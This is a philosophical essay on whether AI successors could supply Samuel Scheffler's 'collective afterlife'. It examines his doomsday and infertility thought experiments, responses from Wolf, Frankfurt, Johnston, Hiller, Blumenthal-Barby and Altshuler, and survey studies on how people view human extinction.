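# Could AI heirs give humanity the afterlife that people care about?

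## The collective afterlife and the two thought experiments

The collective afterlife is the continued life of other people after one's own death. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, introduced the term, which involves nothing supernatural. He thinks death is the irreversible end of a person. Like most people, he takes for granted that others will still be alive after he dies, and he argues that much of what people care about today depends on that.

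Suppose now that nobody can have children any more, and within a century or so the last person will be dead. AI systems will remain, however, and carry on human science and art. They will complete the half-finished proofs, keep the telescopes running and write new string quartets. Does that restore the point of what people are doing now? A composer in the last generation may have stopped writing because soon nobody will be left to listen. It is not obvious whether the news about the AI systems should lead her to start again.

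The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* discusses a 2024 proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça to treat AI successors as a fallback in case a catastrophe wipes out humanity. John Danaher has argued that building "artificial offspring" could make present lives more meaningful, partly because such beings could provide a collective afterlife. Whether they could depends on what people need from those who come after them, which Scheffler tries to work out.

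Scheffler (2012) presented the argument in *The Afterlife*, two Tanner Lectures given at Berkeley in March of that year. Later writers mostly cite the book that grew out of the lectures, *Death and the Afterlife* (Oxford University Press, 2013). According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book adds a third lecture, on death and immortality, as well as comments by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny and Scheffler's replies.

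The collective afterlife does not have to last forever. Scheffler recalls Alvy Singer, the nine-year-old in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks people keep their composure as long as they expect humanity to survive for a long, indefinite time after they die. He is not sure they have a reason for drawing the line there, and he guesses that nobody really knows how to think about billions of years.

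### What it is to value something

Scheffler distinguishes valuing a thing from believing it is valuable. Someone can sincerely believe that Icelandic poetry is valuable but not value it herself, if she never reads it and feels nothing on hearing that a manuscript has burned.

On Scheffler's account, valuing something normally involves at least four things: believing that it is valuable, being susceptible to emotions that vary with how it fares, being disposed to regard those emotions as merited, and being disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for acting. For example, a woman who values her local choir thinks it is a good choir. She is delighted when it sings well and upset when the town council cuts its grant, and she thinks these feelings are warranted. When the choir runs short of tenors, she sees a reason to phone people. Scheffler gives a fuller version of this account in the opening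 essay of his *Equality and Tradition*. In the lectures he also talks about people caring about things and things mattering to them. He grants that these differ from valuing but sets the differences aside.

### The doomsday scenario

The first thought experiment, which Scheffler calls crude and morbid, is the doomsday scenario. In it, you know that you will live out a normal life span, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. How would this knowledge affect the rest of your life?

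He concedes that the story leaves out how you came to know about the asteroid and whether anyone else knows, and that nobody can verify a guess about how people would feel. Still, it seems clear to him that few people would say the collision doesn't matter because they will be dead by then, so events that people will never experience can matter to them. (Thinking about the asteroid is a distressing experience, but there would be nothing to be distressed about if the collision itself did not matter.) It also seems clear to him that few people would weigh the lost joy and friendship against the end of torture and misery.

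Samuel Scheffler thinks most people would feel "profound dismay" if they learned that the Earth would be destroyed 30 days after their own deaths. He traces part of this dismay to what he calls the conservatism of valuing, a nonpolitical term for his view that valuing something normally involves wanting it to be sustained. This matters for AI heirs, meaning AI systems that would carry on human projects after humans are gone, because they might well sustain many of the things people value.

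The dismay would also change what people do. Scheffler's main example is the search for a cure for cancer. Researchers may not find one before the asteroid hits. Even a cure found tomorrow would do good only briefly, and its value lies in sparing large numbers of people over many years. Much scientific research, like political reform and bridge building, also has a distant goal, benefits spread over many years, or both. He is less certain about novels and scholarship, which have no practical goal but are usually written for readers. He doubts that people would be as keen to have children.

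When he says that such projects would become less important to people, he means that each component of valuing would weaken. People would see weaker reasons to pursue the projects, invest less feeling in them, and believe less firmly that they were worthwhile. A researcher who was merely sad about the asteroid, but as convinced as ever that the work was worth doing, would not be an example of this.

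None of this happens when people think about their own deaths. Researchers cheerfully work on cancer knowing that the main benefits will probably come after they have died. Scheffler accepts the truism that nobody sensible pursues a goal she knows to be unreachable. But he is surprised by how willingly people adopt goals that they do not expect anyone to reach in their lifetime, and by how little knowing that they will die weakens that willingness.

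A second worry is that the afterlife might be necessary for things to matter only in the way that oxygen is. Nothing would matter to anyone without oxygen, yet hardly anyone treasures it. Scheffler answers that a lack of oxygen would cause people to stop caring by killing them, whereas they would see the approaching end of humanity as a *reason* why their work mattered less. Humanity's survival also matters to them in its own right.

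The asteroid is a flawed test of attitudes to humanity, though, because everyone you love who outlives you by a month will die suddenly and violently, which alone would horrify anyone. Scheffler thinks that the survival of friends and family also gives people a personalised relation to the future: they can think of it as a social world in which they would still have a place, "like a party one had to leave early". The cancer researcher's loss of interest does not seem to come from such attachments, but the asteroid makes it hard to separate reactions to loved ones' deaths from reactions to the end of humanity.

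### The infertility scenario

To separate them, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and there has been no recorded birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can live out a normal life, and then humanity will end.

In the infertility scenario nobody dies early, so any dismay that remains cannot be about the premature deaths of people you love. As Scheffler wrote in his 2013 newspaper article *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, the only change from ordinary life is that no new people will come into existence. Nobody alive could be attached as individuals to the people who would have been born, because they are nobody in particular.

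Scheffler admits that the separation is not perfect. Nations, religions and traditions would still die out sooner than they otherwise would have, and people devoted to them would mourn them for their own sake. But he thinks the end of humanity as such would affect people beyond these losses. The example of the cancer researcher supports this, since her work was not for any particular nation or tradition.

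James describes an apathetic society. Suicides rise, and the people who remain complain of listlessness and a constant headache. Interest in sex declines, so the British government opens pornography shops to stimulate desire, in the hope that the infertility is temporary. The narrator, Theo Faron, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, music, food and wine, but he seldom feels pleasure, and when he does, he finds it hard to tell from pain. Scheffler finds the core of this believable, though he grants that a novelist's speculations have no special authority.

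There is also a selfish explanation for the despair. When the youngest people alive grow old, there will be no nurses, no economy and nobody to grow food. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that people in the novel hoard goods to prepare for this, and that the hoarding contributes to the breakdown. This makes it hard to tell from James's novel how much people care whether humanity continues.

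Scheffler answers this explanation by imagining that the last generation has "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots" to keep them comfortable to the end. If people dreaded human extinction only because they feared a neglected old age, those with robots could contemplate it as calmly as they now contemplate their own deaths. He finds that incredible, and it is hard to disagree. But these robots only nurse people, and no research or music continues after the last patient dies. The example therefore shows that machines cannot solve the problem by making the last humans comfortable, but leaves open whether they could solve it by continuing what the humans were doing.

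### The afterlife conjecture

Scheffler draws the afterlife conjecture, on which the rest of his argument depends, from the infertility scenario. He supposes that people in an infertile world would "lose confidence in the value of many sorts of activities", "cease to see reason to engage in many familiar sorts of pursuits", and become "emotionally detached from many of those activities and pursuits". These three effects correspond to the beliefs, reasons and emotions in his definition of valuing. He limits the claim to "many" activities, and he expects some things, such as relief from severe pain, to matter as much as ever.

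This is a prediction about psychology, and Scheffler does not claim to have established it. He finds it plausible, hopes his audience will agree, and then assumes it is true to see what follows. His support consists of the novel, his own reflection and some conversations. In the newspaper essay, he reports that most people he has discussed the asteroid with would find the knowledge profoundly disturbing. That is some evidence, but much weaker than a survey would provide, and people could be disturbed without losing confidence in the value of their work.

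Scheffler often uses "we" and "our" in the lectures to mean himself and whoever shares his attitudes, however many people that turns out to be. He borrows the label "wait-and-see" from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it for speaking on behalf of everybody and retreating only when challenged, but Scheffler concedes from the outset that the attitudes are not universal. He also excludes, at least initially, the large group of people who believe in a personal afterlife. Mark Johnston, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, remarks that the reactions Scheffler expects of "us" are invariably Scheffler's own "writ large". The conjecture is best read as a claim about secular people with long-range projects, and a reader can understand it without sharing their attitudes.

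Scheffler lists four kinds of activity that would be in danger. Goal-directed projects, such as cancer research or making buildings safer in earthquakes, would fail because the end of humanity would thwart their goals. Creative work would lose the imagined future audience on which its success tacitly depends. The third kind is practices that exist partly to keep certain values alive over time, especially practices that belong to a tradition. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, gives rabbinical study, stamp collecting and Cajun cooking as examples, and observes that home brewers may begin for the fun and the beer, but those who stick with it usually come to want there to be brewers after them. Finally, people who work for the survival and flourishing of a nation or community could no longer hope to succeed.

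These activities need different things from the future. The cure needs beneficiaries, the quartet needs listeners, Talmud study needs students to continue it, and the nation needs members. An AI system might meet one of these needs but not another, so whether AI heirs would be adequate may depend on the activity.

Scheffler also suggests, more speculatively, that even pleasures that do not seem to depend on anything beyond themselves might fade in an infertile world, such as walking in the hills, reading, understanding how something works, food, drink and sex. He reasons that people see these goods as parts of a good human life, and may picture a human life as having a place in a chain of generations. Without the rest of the chain, he thinks, it is no longer clear that reading *The Catcher in the Rye* or eating an excellent meal would be as rewarding. He expects some readers to find this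 implausible and says that people's reactions might vary a good deal. The conjecture does not depend on this suggestion. If he were right, however, AI heirs would have to count as later links in the chain to restore these pleasures, as well as provide an audience and continue research.

Scheffler concludes from the conjecture that, in one respect, the future existence of strangers matters more to people than their own survival does. Everyone now alive will die before very long, and people do not treat this as a catastrophe, but they would regard the infertility scenario as one. The conclusion has attracted a lot of attention, and Hiller and Johnston both dispute the comparison. The question about AI heirs does not require settling this dispute, because it needs only the claim that present activities depend on the future, however people would rank that future against their own lives.

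### Three dependence theses

"Depend" can mean several things here, so Scheffler separates three theses. The attitudinal thesis is that if people lost confidence that there would be a collective afterlife, many things would come to matter less to them. The evaluative thesis is that things are valuable only if there will be an afterlife, whatever anyone believes. The justificatory thesis is that people have good reason to attach importance to things only if there will in fact be an afterlife. All three allow exceptions, such as the relief of pain.

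Scheffler illustrates the difference between the afterlife and mere confidence in it with a story about a drug. People in the infertile world have stopped caring about their work, and an all-powerful being offers to help in one of two ways. It can restore the afterlife, together with a fully justified belief in it, or it can give everyone a drug that induces the false belief that humanity will continue. Either would get researchers working again. If only confidence mattered, the two offers would be equally good, but Scheffler expects that people would not see them that way. He thinks that people considering the drug would feel they were about to make a mistake, because their work would seem to matter without really mattering.

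The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis, since both are about what people would think and feel. Its support for the other two theses is indirect and weaker than it may look. It suggests that people tacitly accept that the value of their activities, and their justification for caring about them, depend on a real afterlife, but people could be wrong about that. Scheffler acknowledges that the last historian might lose heart over his planned research on Bulgarian military history even though the research was as valuable as ever. He does not find it plausible that cancer research or efforts to keep a community going would likewise keep their value. He is undecided about purely intellectual work, though he is tempted to say that the historian would have discovered something about how far the value of his work depends on its place in a continuing human history.

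A false belief about AI heirs would closely resemble the drug. Suppose the last generation were convinced that AI systems would go on listening to their music and arguing about their philosophy, when in fact the systems would only store the files. The belief might keep people composing, which is all the attitudinal thesis requires, but by the standard of the drug example it would still be a deception. Whether AI heirs could give people what they want from the future, and not just keep them motivated, depends on what the systems would actually be like and do.

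Johnston extends this reasoning. If the prospect of extinction would make people reasonably lose heart, so would some futures in which humanity survives. He imagines Mafia-like families battling across the galaxy, humans as placid fodder for hungry aliens, and a world in which everyone does nothing but take part in reality shows. So the argument, if it works at all, seems to show that people need a future containing lives with something of value in them. Johnston is unsure whether Scheffler would agree, but he does not see how one could stop at the weaker claim that people need only the survival of the species. A further question is whether the species needs to survive at all, which Scheffler took up in the lectures only in a footnote about nonhuman persons.

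## Scheffler's own answer on whether the survivors must be human

Scheffler takes up nonhuman survivors in the thirteenth footnote of his first lecture. In the main text he uses "human beings" and "people" as if they meant the same thing, but many philosophers think a member of another species could in principle be a person, meaning a being with the reason, self-awareness and agency that usually ground full moral standing. He therefore imagines that a new species of nonhuman person suddenly emerges on earth as humans disappear, and asks whether this would be enough to restore our confidence in the value of what we do.

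If it would, he reasons, then perhaps we care that there are persons, whatever their species. If it would not, perhaps we care about human beings in particular. He also raises the possibility that we care about neither, but about the survival of people who share our values and want to carry on our traditions and ways of life. In that case, nonhuman persons with our values might do just as well as human descendants, and human descendants without our values would not give us what we care about.

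Scheffler thinks most of us hope our central values will live on in later generations, but that we also want human beings to survive for other reasons. He points out that we want humanity to continue even though we know its values and cultures will change in ways we cannot foresee, some of which we would dislike. He thinks nonhuman persons might provide "some consolation" if humans died out, and that how much would depend on what the new species was like and how its history was related to ours. He doubts its arrival would seem as good to us as our own species' survival, partly because he doubts these persons would give us a personalised relation to the future.

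The point about changing values is weaker than it looks. People may accept that values will change because they expect the change to be gradual and partial, so that their great-grandchildren will still play the violin and disapprove of cruelty. That doesn't mean anyone would welcome humans whose values had changed completely. The doubt about a personalised relation is more convincing if the new species appears from nowhere than if its members have grown up within human traditions.

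Scheffler's answer also does not quite match his question. He asks whether the new species would restore our confidence in what we do, and he replies that it might console us but would probably not seem as good. A second-best outcome could still restore that confidence. A baker who had hoped her daughter would take over the shop may be a little sad when an apprentice does, but she still has every reason to teach him her recipes. Consolation can also fall well short of restoring confidence. So the composer in the last generation could agree with the whole footnote and still not know whether to start writing again.

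In *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Blumenthal-Barby asks how far from "humanity" we could get and still find a collective afterlife consoling, and she notes that Scheffler did not think caregiver robots would suffice. But he discussed them only as nurses, in his reply to the selfish explanation for the despair, so we can infer very little from his view of them about what he would think of AI heirs.

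### What people say about extinction

Scheffler admits that these questions are empirical insofar as they concern how we would react, and that they are extremely difficult to answer because the circumstances are so unfamiliar. Since he gave the lectures, psychologists have begun asking people about human extinction.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, ran an experiment close to the infertility scenario. They asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that sterilises 80% of people, and one that sterilises everybody. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked this group which was worse, the step from no catastrophe to 80% or the step from 80% to everybody. About 47% of the British participants and 29% of the Americans chose the second step, which ends humanity.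 When the catastrophe killed people instead of sterilising them, the figures were 23% and 19%, although the difference between the two scenarios was not statistically significant for the Americans.

Even with nobody dying early, more than half of participants did not see the end of humanity as the larger part of the loss. This is some evidence against the idea that nearly everyone would find the infertility scenario uniquely terrible. It does not refute the afterlife conjecture, because participants judged only how bad the outcomes were. A person could think that most of the harm is done before the last fifth of humanity becomes infertile, and still lose interest in her research when that happens.

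Another group read about a catastrophe that kills people, and was told that humanity would have a long and wonderful future if it survived. In this group, 77% of the British participants and 67% of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad. But the researchers also told them that extinction would mean "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". This combines two of the things that Scheffler tries to separate, the loss of humanity and the loss of its knowledge and culture. AI heirs could keep the knowledge and culture going in a world without humans, and the figures do not show which loss the participants minded.

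Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people more directly why extinction would be bad. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to fulfil a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad, which fits Scheffler's view of the caregiver robots. AI heirs might prevent the loss of progress, but it is much less clear whether they would count as the future generations we have a duty to protect.

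### Five test cases

To find out which feature of the survivors matters, we need cases that vary the features separately. In each case below, people alive today live out comfortable lives and know what will come after them.

| Case | What comes after us | Persons? | Human? | Do they come from us? | Do they share our values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survivors | Nobody, and nothing continues human activities | – | – | – | – |
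| Caretaker machines | Machines that keep the libraries dry, the pianos tuned and the telescopes running | No | No | Yes, we built them | No, they value nothing |
| Strangers | A new species with its own concerns and no interest in ours | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI heirs | AI persons who compose, do research and argue about philosophy | Yes | No | Yes, we built them | Yes |
| Estranged humans | Later generations who care about nothing that we care about | Yes | Yes | Yes, by descent | No |

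Comparing no survivors with the caretaker machines isolates how much we care about preserving the things we value. If the composer feels better when she learns that her scores will be preserved for ten thousand years, she values their mere survival. Comparing no survivors with the strangers isolates how much we care that persons exist, because the strangers give us nothing else we were hoping for.

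The caretaker machines and the AI heirs both come from us and keep the telescopes running. If we would much rather have the heirs, it must be because we want somebody to care what the telescopes find.

Strangers and estranged humans are both persons who do not share our values, so anyone who prefers the estranged humans is giving weight to humanity itself or to descent from us. Someone with no preference probably does not care about the human species as such. This is a cleaner test than Scheffler's own, since he does not specify the new species' values. If its arrival restored our confidence, we would not know whether we were responding to the existence of persons or assuming that they would share our values.

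Strangers and AI heirs differ in both origin and values, and Scheffler's remark about consolation suggests that both differences could matter. Two variants of the case separate origin from values. In the first, the strangers find our archives and take up our mathematics with enthusiasm, so they share some of our values but do not come from us. In the second, we build AI persons who then lose interest in everything human. If the strangers in the first variant console us more than the AI persons in the second, shared values matter more to us than origin.

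The starkest choice, between AI heirs who share our values and estranged humans who do not, is a poor test of whether humanity matters at all, because somebody who picks the heirs may still give humanity some weight but give shared values more. To test that, we have to compare the AI heirs with the ordinary human descendants most of us expect to have, who will share many of our values. Scheffler's doubt implies that the heirs would come second in this comparison, while Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, holds that human-like beings with similar personhood, goals and aspirations would be enough.

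What Scheffler would think of the estranged humans is less clear. He rejects the view that only shared values matter, which would make these people's survival no help to us. But he also thinks we hope that our descendants will keep our most important values, and these people have kept none of them. Mark Johnston describes a world of reality shows that he thinks would make people lose heart just as extinction would, and that world is a fairly mild version of this case.

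### Recognition and shared values

Blumenthal-Barby raises her question about how far we can get from humanity in connection with transhumanism and human enhancement, through which people might gradually move away from being human. Elsewhere she considers three answers, which are that the collective afterlife must be human, that it must include creatures who recognise our existence, reasons, values and contributions, and that it must include creatures who value similar things to us. She rejects the first and argues for the other two.

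She also thinks Scheffler has misplaced the importance of the collective afterlife. In her view, it matters mainly because it helps us come to terms with death and see our lives as meaningful, more than because it affects what is valuable. This makes the demand for recognition easier to understand. A woman facing death may want somebody to know that she lived and why she did what she did, even if her work would have been just as good without that.

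Survivors could recognise us without having similar values, and vice versa. Historians can explain why Aztec priests thought human sacrifice was necessary, and can admire the temples, without approving of the practice. Estranged humans might understand us equally well and still value nothing that we valued. Strangers might love geometry and string quartets but never learn that we existed. The caretaker machines don't have similar values, and they recognise us only if a catalogue entry counts as recognition. Of the five cases, only the AI heirs clearly satisfy both of her conditions.

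Her view therefore favours AI heirs over estranged humans, and it may favour them too strongly. If survivors must have values similar to ours, a future of estranged humans does not contain the kind of collective afterlife that matters, however well those people live. Many of us would find that prospect sad but still better than no survivors. Parents whose son rejects everything they stand for do not usually feel they might as well have had no son. They love him as an individual, and nobody can love people who will be born in three hundred years that way, so the comparison is not decisive. But estranged humans might also return to our values one day, especially if our libraries survived. It seems more plausible that recognition and shared values make a future better for us than that a future without them could not help us at all.

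### Survival through traces

Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, also concludes that the afterlife need not be human, but he reaches this conclusion by asking why the afterlife matters to us. He starts from the fact that we are mortal and choose our projects accordingly. We can do very little in one lifetime, so it makes sense to take on work that other people can continue. Immortal beings might instead set out to document the extinction of every star as it happened, and they would have to give up the project if they discovered they were going to die.

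Altshuler observes that mortals want to leave traces of themselves. A trace has to express something about who we are, so hair samples and nail clippings don't count. To explain why we want to leave traces, he borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that survival is a matter of degree. For Parfit, a person's survival consists in connections between mental states, such as remembering an earlier experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Death breaks the direct connections, but some indirect ones remain, because other people will remember her, have thoughts that hers influenced, and act on her advice. Altshuler concludes that leaving traces is a humble way of surviving. But it works only if somebody recognises the traces and has new experiences because of them, which is why we need others to live on after us.

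Many philosophers reject Parfit's account of survival. Altshuler replies that if they are right, our concern for the afterlife is irrational, but we still have it because we want to survive.

Altshuler's argument leaves room for nonhuman survivors, but the ones he discusses are animals. If an asteroid is about to destroy the earth, there is little point in saving the African rhino. In the infertility scenario, protecting rhinos from humans until humans are gone could become more urgent, and people could finish the job. The rhinos would owe their lives partly to us, but they would not remember us or respond to anything individual about us. Altshuler therefore calls their survival only "the next best thing to an afterlife", and a weak replacement for one. He concludes that we should care more about the species that humanity's own continuation threatens. He draws no conclusion about artificial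 persons, although his account has clear implications for them.

With no survivors, nobody would read the traces we leave. Altshuler considers the philosopher Robin Le Poidevin's suggestion that past lives are in a sense eternal because the past is as real as the present. He finds little comfort in this, because no being living in time could read such a trace. The rhinos have experiences but cannot read our traces, and caretaker machines would preserve every trace perfectly without experiencing anything in response. Strangers who dug up our libraries and became absorbed in them could give us what Altshuler thinks we want. AI heirs who listened to the composer's quartets and wrote new ones in reply would do so more reliably, provided they really had experiences.

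Altshuler's account is also more favorable to the estranged humans than Blumenthal-Barby's. Children are among the traces that people leave, and he remarks that people seem to care more about having descendants than about everyone knowing whose descendants they are. Estranged humans could therefore give their ancestors a little of what they wanted, even if they never read their ancestors' books, but this would not help a childless composer whose work they had thrown away.

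Altshuler's account fits artists better than it fits cancer researchers. A researcher might be happy for patients to benefit from a cure that nobody connected with her, because she wants them to get well. If AI heirs studied all her experiments, she would to that extent survive on Altshuler's view, but there would still be no patients. He allows that we may have reasons for caring about the afterlife that have nothing to do with our own survival. Her wish for patients to get well seems to be one of them, and AI heirs might not be able to satisfy it.

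## How much depends on an afterlife and what AI heirs could restore

AI heirs can only restore what the end of humanity would take away. That would be little if the last generation would happily go on composing, cooking and studying, and a great deal if nearly everything people cared about would lose its point. Scheffler's position is somewhere in between, because he thinks some things would matter as much as ever in an infertile world.

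### What would keep its importance

Scheffler's clearest exception is relief from severe pain. He doesn't expect that news about humanity's future would make someone with kidney stones want the pain to stop any less.

He also expects friendship and other close relationships to remain important, and perhaps to become more so, since people facing a catastrophe together would need comfort and solidarity. But he is less sure about this than about pain. Friends usually have interests outside the friendship, and two astronomers who have both given up on astronomy may have less to say to each other. Friendship is also part of how people picture a whole human life, and the infertility scenario might upset that picture.

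Another exception is the afterlife itself, which would still matter to people in an infertile world even though they knew there would be none. They would mind very much that nobody was coming after them. Even if AI heirs restored the point of every scientific and artistic project, people could still mourn the end of humanity, as a widow with a full and interesting life can still miss her husband.

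Scheffler's last example is games. A Monopoly player cares about putting a hotel on her property, although she knows that the hotel has no importance outside the game. Her ambition is already pointless, so the end of humanity can't make it pointless. Pain relief is also independent of the afterlife, but because it matters so much rather than so little.

Even so, he isn't sure that people would go on playing games. Games are partly a rest from things that really matter, and in an infertile world there might be too few of those things for people to need a rest. Or people might turn to games because pretend importance was the best they could get, much as the characters in P. D. James's novel dote on dolls and pets because there are no babies. The last generation might likewise become very attached to AI heirs, but that would not show that the heirs were an adequate substitute.

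### Whether people would carry on anyway

Several critics think the list of exceptions should be much longer. In Hiller's summary, Susan Wolf, a commentator in the 2013 book, argues that people who learned there would be no more generations could still find value in their present lives, and that this would motivate them to live worthwhile ones.

Harry Frankfurt, another commentator, points to things that people value for their own sake. According to *How the Afterlife Matters*, Oxford University Press' study questions on his comment, these include music, friendship and creative activity, and he thinks painting pictures and writing novels would not lose their importance. He also expects people to react to the end of humanity in different ways.

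Frankfurt is surely right that a painter can enjoy painting without thinking about posterity. But people often value the same activity both for its own sake and for its results. A novelist might keep writing on a desert island because she loves it, and still be miserable that nobody will read the book. Frankfurt and Scheffler seem to disagree mainly about how much of the value of such work would remain without readers, and AI heirs could help only with the value that would be lost.

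Mark Johnston, in Boston Review, defends what he calls self-standing joy, which he finds in eating, moving about, talking with friends, making love, playing games, music, nature and raising children (though in an infertile world there would soon be no children to raise). Such joy is a fitting response to the activity itself, and nothing has to happen later to justify it. He also sees value in helping people who are in distress now and being thankful for what humanity has already had.

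Scheffler suspects that even these pleasures might fade. He and Johnston could both be right, because Johnston is talking about whether joy would still be appropriate and Scheffler about whether people would still feel it. A depressed person, for example, may not enjoy a meal that is as good as ever. Johnston expects that the approaching end would mute people's thankfulness, but he doesn't think this would make thankfulness inappropriate.

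People might also change what they value without valuing less. A doctor who gave up looking for a cure might devote herself to the patients she already had. A mathematician might keep working on a problem she never expected to solve, because she thinks that working on it is a good way to spend a life. People like this would plan less for the long term, but their society need not be the apathetic one that James describes. This seems to me the strongest objection to Scheffler's gloomier predictions. It is a much weaker objection to the afterlife conjecture, since the doctor has stopped seeing a reason to look for a cure.

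Hiller mainly argues against Scheffler's claim that future strangers matter more to people than their own survival does. He imagines somebody crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. She can survive losing either the apples or the oranges, but not both. The oranges are not more valuable just because losing them would kill her once the apples are gone. In *The Children of Men*, people face both their own deaths and the absence of future generations, so their despair cannot show which loss matters more.

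The fruit basket example also helps in thinking about AI heirs. People can bear their own deaths partly because other people will live after them. If there were no such people, AI heirs might take their place, like a third kind of fruit that keeps someone alive when the other two are gone. The example doesn't show that AI heirs could fill this role.

Hiller also suspects that some of the despair would come from disappointment. If a woman spends her life working towards a goal and then learns that nobody will ever reach it, she may well despair, but she might have been fine if she had chosen a different goal. Scheffler considers this and finds it more plausible that people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. Neither has evidence. The last children born would be the best test, because they would choose their careers knowing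 what was coming. Perhaps they would become cooks and physiotherapists instead of cancer researchers, and live reasonably well.

### Alvy Singer and the Ponzi scheme

Scheffler says Alvy Singer might have a point about his homework if the universe were going to end soon after Alvy's natural death. But if the end of everything makes homework pointless, it isn't obvious why the date should matter. Perhaps Alvy is right, or perhaps people in the infertile world would also be wrong to think that a coming end makes what they do pointless, even though their end is much closer.

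For many projects, it matters when humanity ends because a later end lets more people benefit. A cure for cancer could help people for as long as there are people, and the eventual end of the universe wouldn't undo that help. If the last human dies in eighty years, most of those patients will never exist. So a cancer researcher needs a future long enough to contain many patients, but not an endless one. That gives her a good reason to mind a near end more than a distant one, which is the kind of reason Scheffler wasn't sure people had.

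Some people's reasons for wanting humanity to continue may not extend very far into the future. Johnston reports that Wolf and Frankfurt both object to Scheffler's claim that the infertility scenario reveals limits to human egoism. If the end of humanity would destroy people's motivation to live lives they value, each of them has a self-regarding reason to hope it doesn't happen. Johnston adds that humanity might only have to last a few more generations to satisfy such a reason. Scheffler replies that little depends on the word "egoism". But whether the reason is self-regarding matters for AI heirs, because heirs who broke down after two hundred years might be enough to keep the last humans motivated but would not satisfy someone who wanted mathematics to continue for its own sake.

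Johnston thinks the dependence has a much worse consequence, because it implies that no human life is value-laden. If people would lose heart at the prospect of a future without any worthwhile lives, he says, it is tempting to conclude that people can live value-laden lives only if some later people do so too. (John Danaher, in an article for IEET, similarly requires that later generations share some of our values and do not live in abject misery.) But humanity will end, and the last generation will have no successors, so on this view their lives will not be value-laden. Their parents will then have no successors with value-laden lives, so their parents' lives will not be value-laden either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, back to the first humans.

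Johnston calls such a requirement a Ponzi condition, after the fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Only an infinite supply of new generations could satisfy it. He compares it with a remark he heard at a dinner party, that nobody can flourish unless they have children who flourish, which would mean that nobody has ever flourished.

The regress starts only if the last generation's lives contain too little of value to count. Johnston thinks self-standing joy is enough to stop it. Scheffler's exceptions could also stop it, because people in his infertile world still have friends, and he says their ability to lead value-laden lives would be seriously eroded, not that it would disappear. But he also says that the very idea that things matter can keep a secure place in our thinking only if humanity has a future, which is much closer to the view Johnston attacks.

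A toy model shows how much depends on whether the last generation's lives have any value of their own. Suppose the value of a generation's lives is *a + bv*, where *a* is the value they have regardless of what comes next, *v* is the value of the next generation's lives, and *b* is a fraction between zero and one. The last generation's lives are then worth *a*, the previous generation's are worth *a + ab*, and the value for earlier generations approaches a limit of *a*/(1 − *b*). If *a* is zero, every generation's lives are worth zero, which is Johnston's regress.

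If *a* is 1 and *b* is one half, the last generation gets 1 and the one before it gets 1.5. A generation with nine others after it gets about 1.998, and no generation can get more than 2. In this model, the end of humanity would be a serious loss to the people who lived through it but would make no noticeable difference to Alvy. The numbers are invented, and Hiller's fruit example shows that values don't always add up so neatly.

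If Johnston is right about what people need from the future, AI heirs that replace the next generation would increase the value of the last humans' lives only if their own lives had some value. Machines that merely looked after the libraries for ten million years would add nothing, because any number of lives without value still adds up to zero. Nor would it be enough for AI heirs to pass human culture on to more AI heirs.

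### What the experiments measured

Hiller urges philosophers to work with social scientists because how much people value future generations is an empirical question. The experiment by Schubert and colleagues on partial and total catastrophes had two more versions, one about zebras and one with a reminder to think about the long term. Each of the 1,251 British and 855 American participants saw one version. The table shows how many of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order found the total catastrophe uniquely bad.

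| What the catastrophe does | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilises people | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder to think about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, but humanity has a long and wonderful future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

The researchers think participants who read about mass death focused on the victims. The zebra case supports this, since participants more easily saw the loss of a whole species as a separate harm when they weren't thinking about dead people.

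The reminder is more relevant to Scheffler. Participants were reminded that humanity could have a long future if some people survived and would have none if everybody died. Although this is obvious, the reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. That fits Scheffler's view that people don't notice how much they depend on the afterlife because they take it for granted. But the reminder also included a request to consider the long-term consequences, so some participants may simply have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

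Frankfurt's expectation that people's reactions would differ looks right, at least for judgements about how bad extinction would be. Among 196 Oxford students, 37% of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version. The figure was 86% in a group of 71 people who considered reducing the risk of such catastrophes the most important cause. In another sample of 183 Americans, participants who expected a better future also thought that extinction would be worse (the correlation was 0.51). Like the last row of the table, this suggests that people care about what the future will be like as well as whether there will be one.

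People may also care about how long humanity lasts. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, compared a humanity of one million people at a time lasting 300,000 years with a humanity of one billion people at a time lasting 300 years. People preferred the smaller, longer-lasting humanity, even though the total number of people and their happiness were the same. So they seem to want humanity to continue for reasons beyond the number of happy lives. The researchers planned a follow-up study on whether knowing that humanity will continue for a long time gives people a greater sense of personal meaning. That would test Scheffler's conjecture much more directly than asking people how bad extinction would be.

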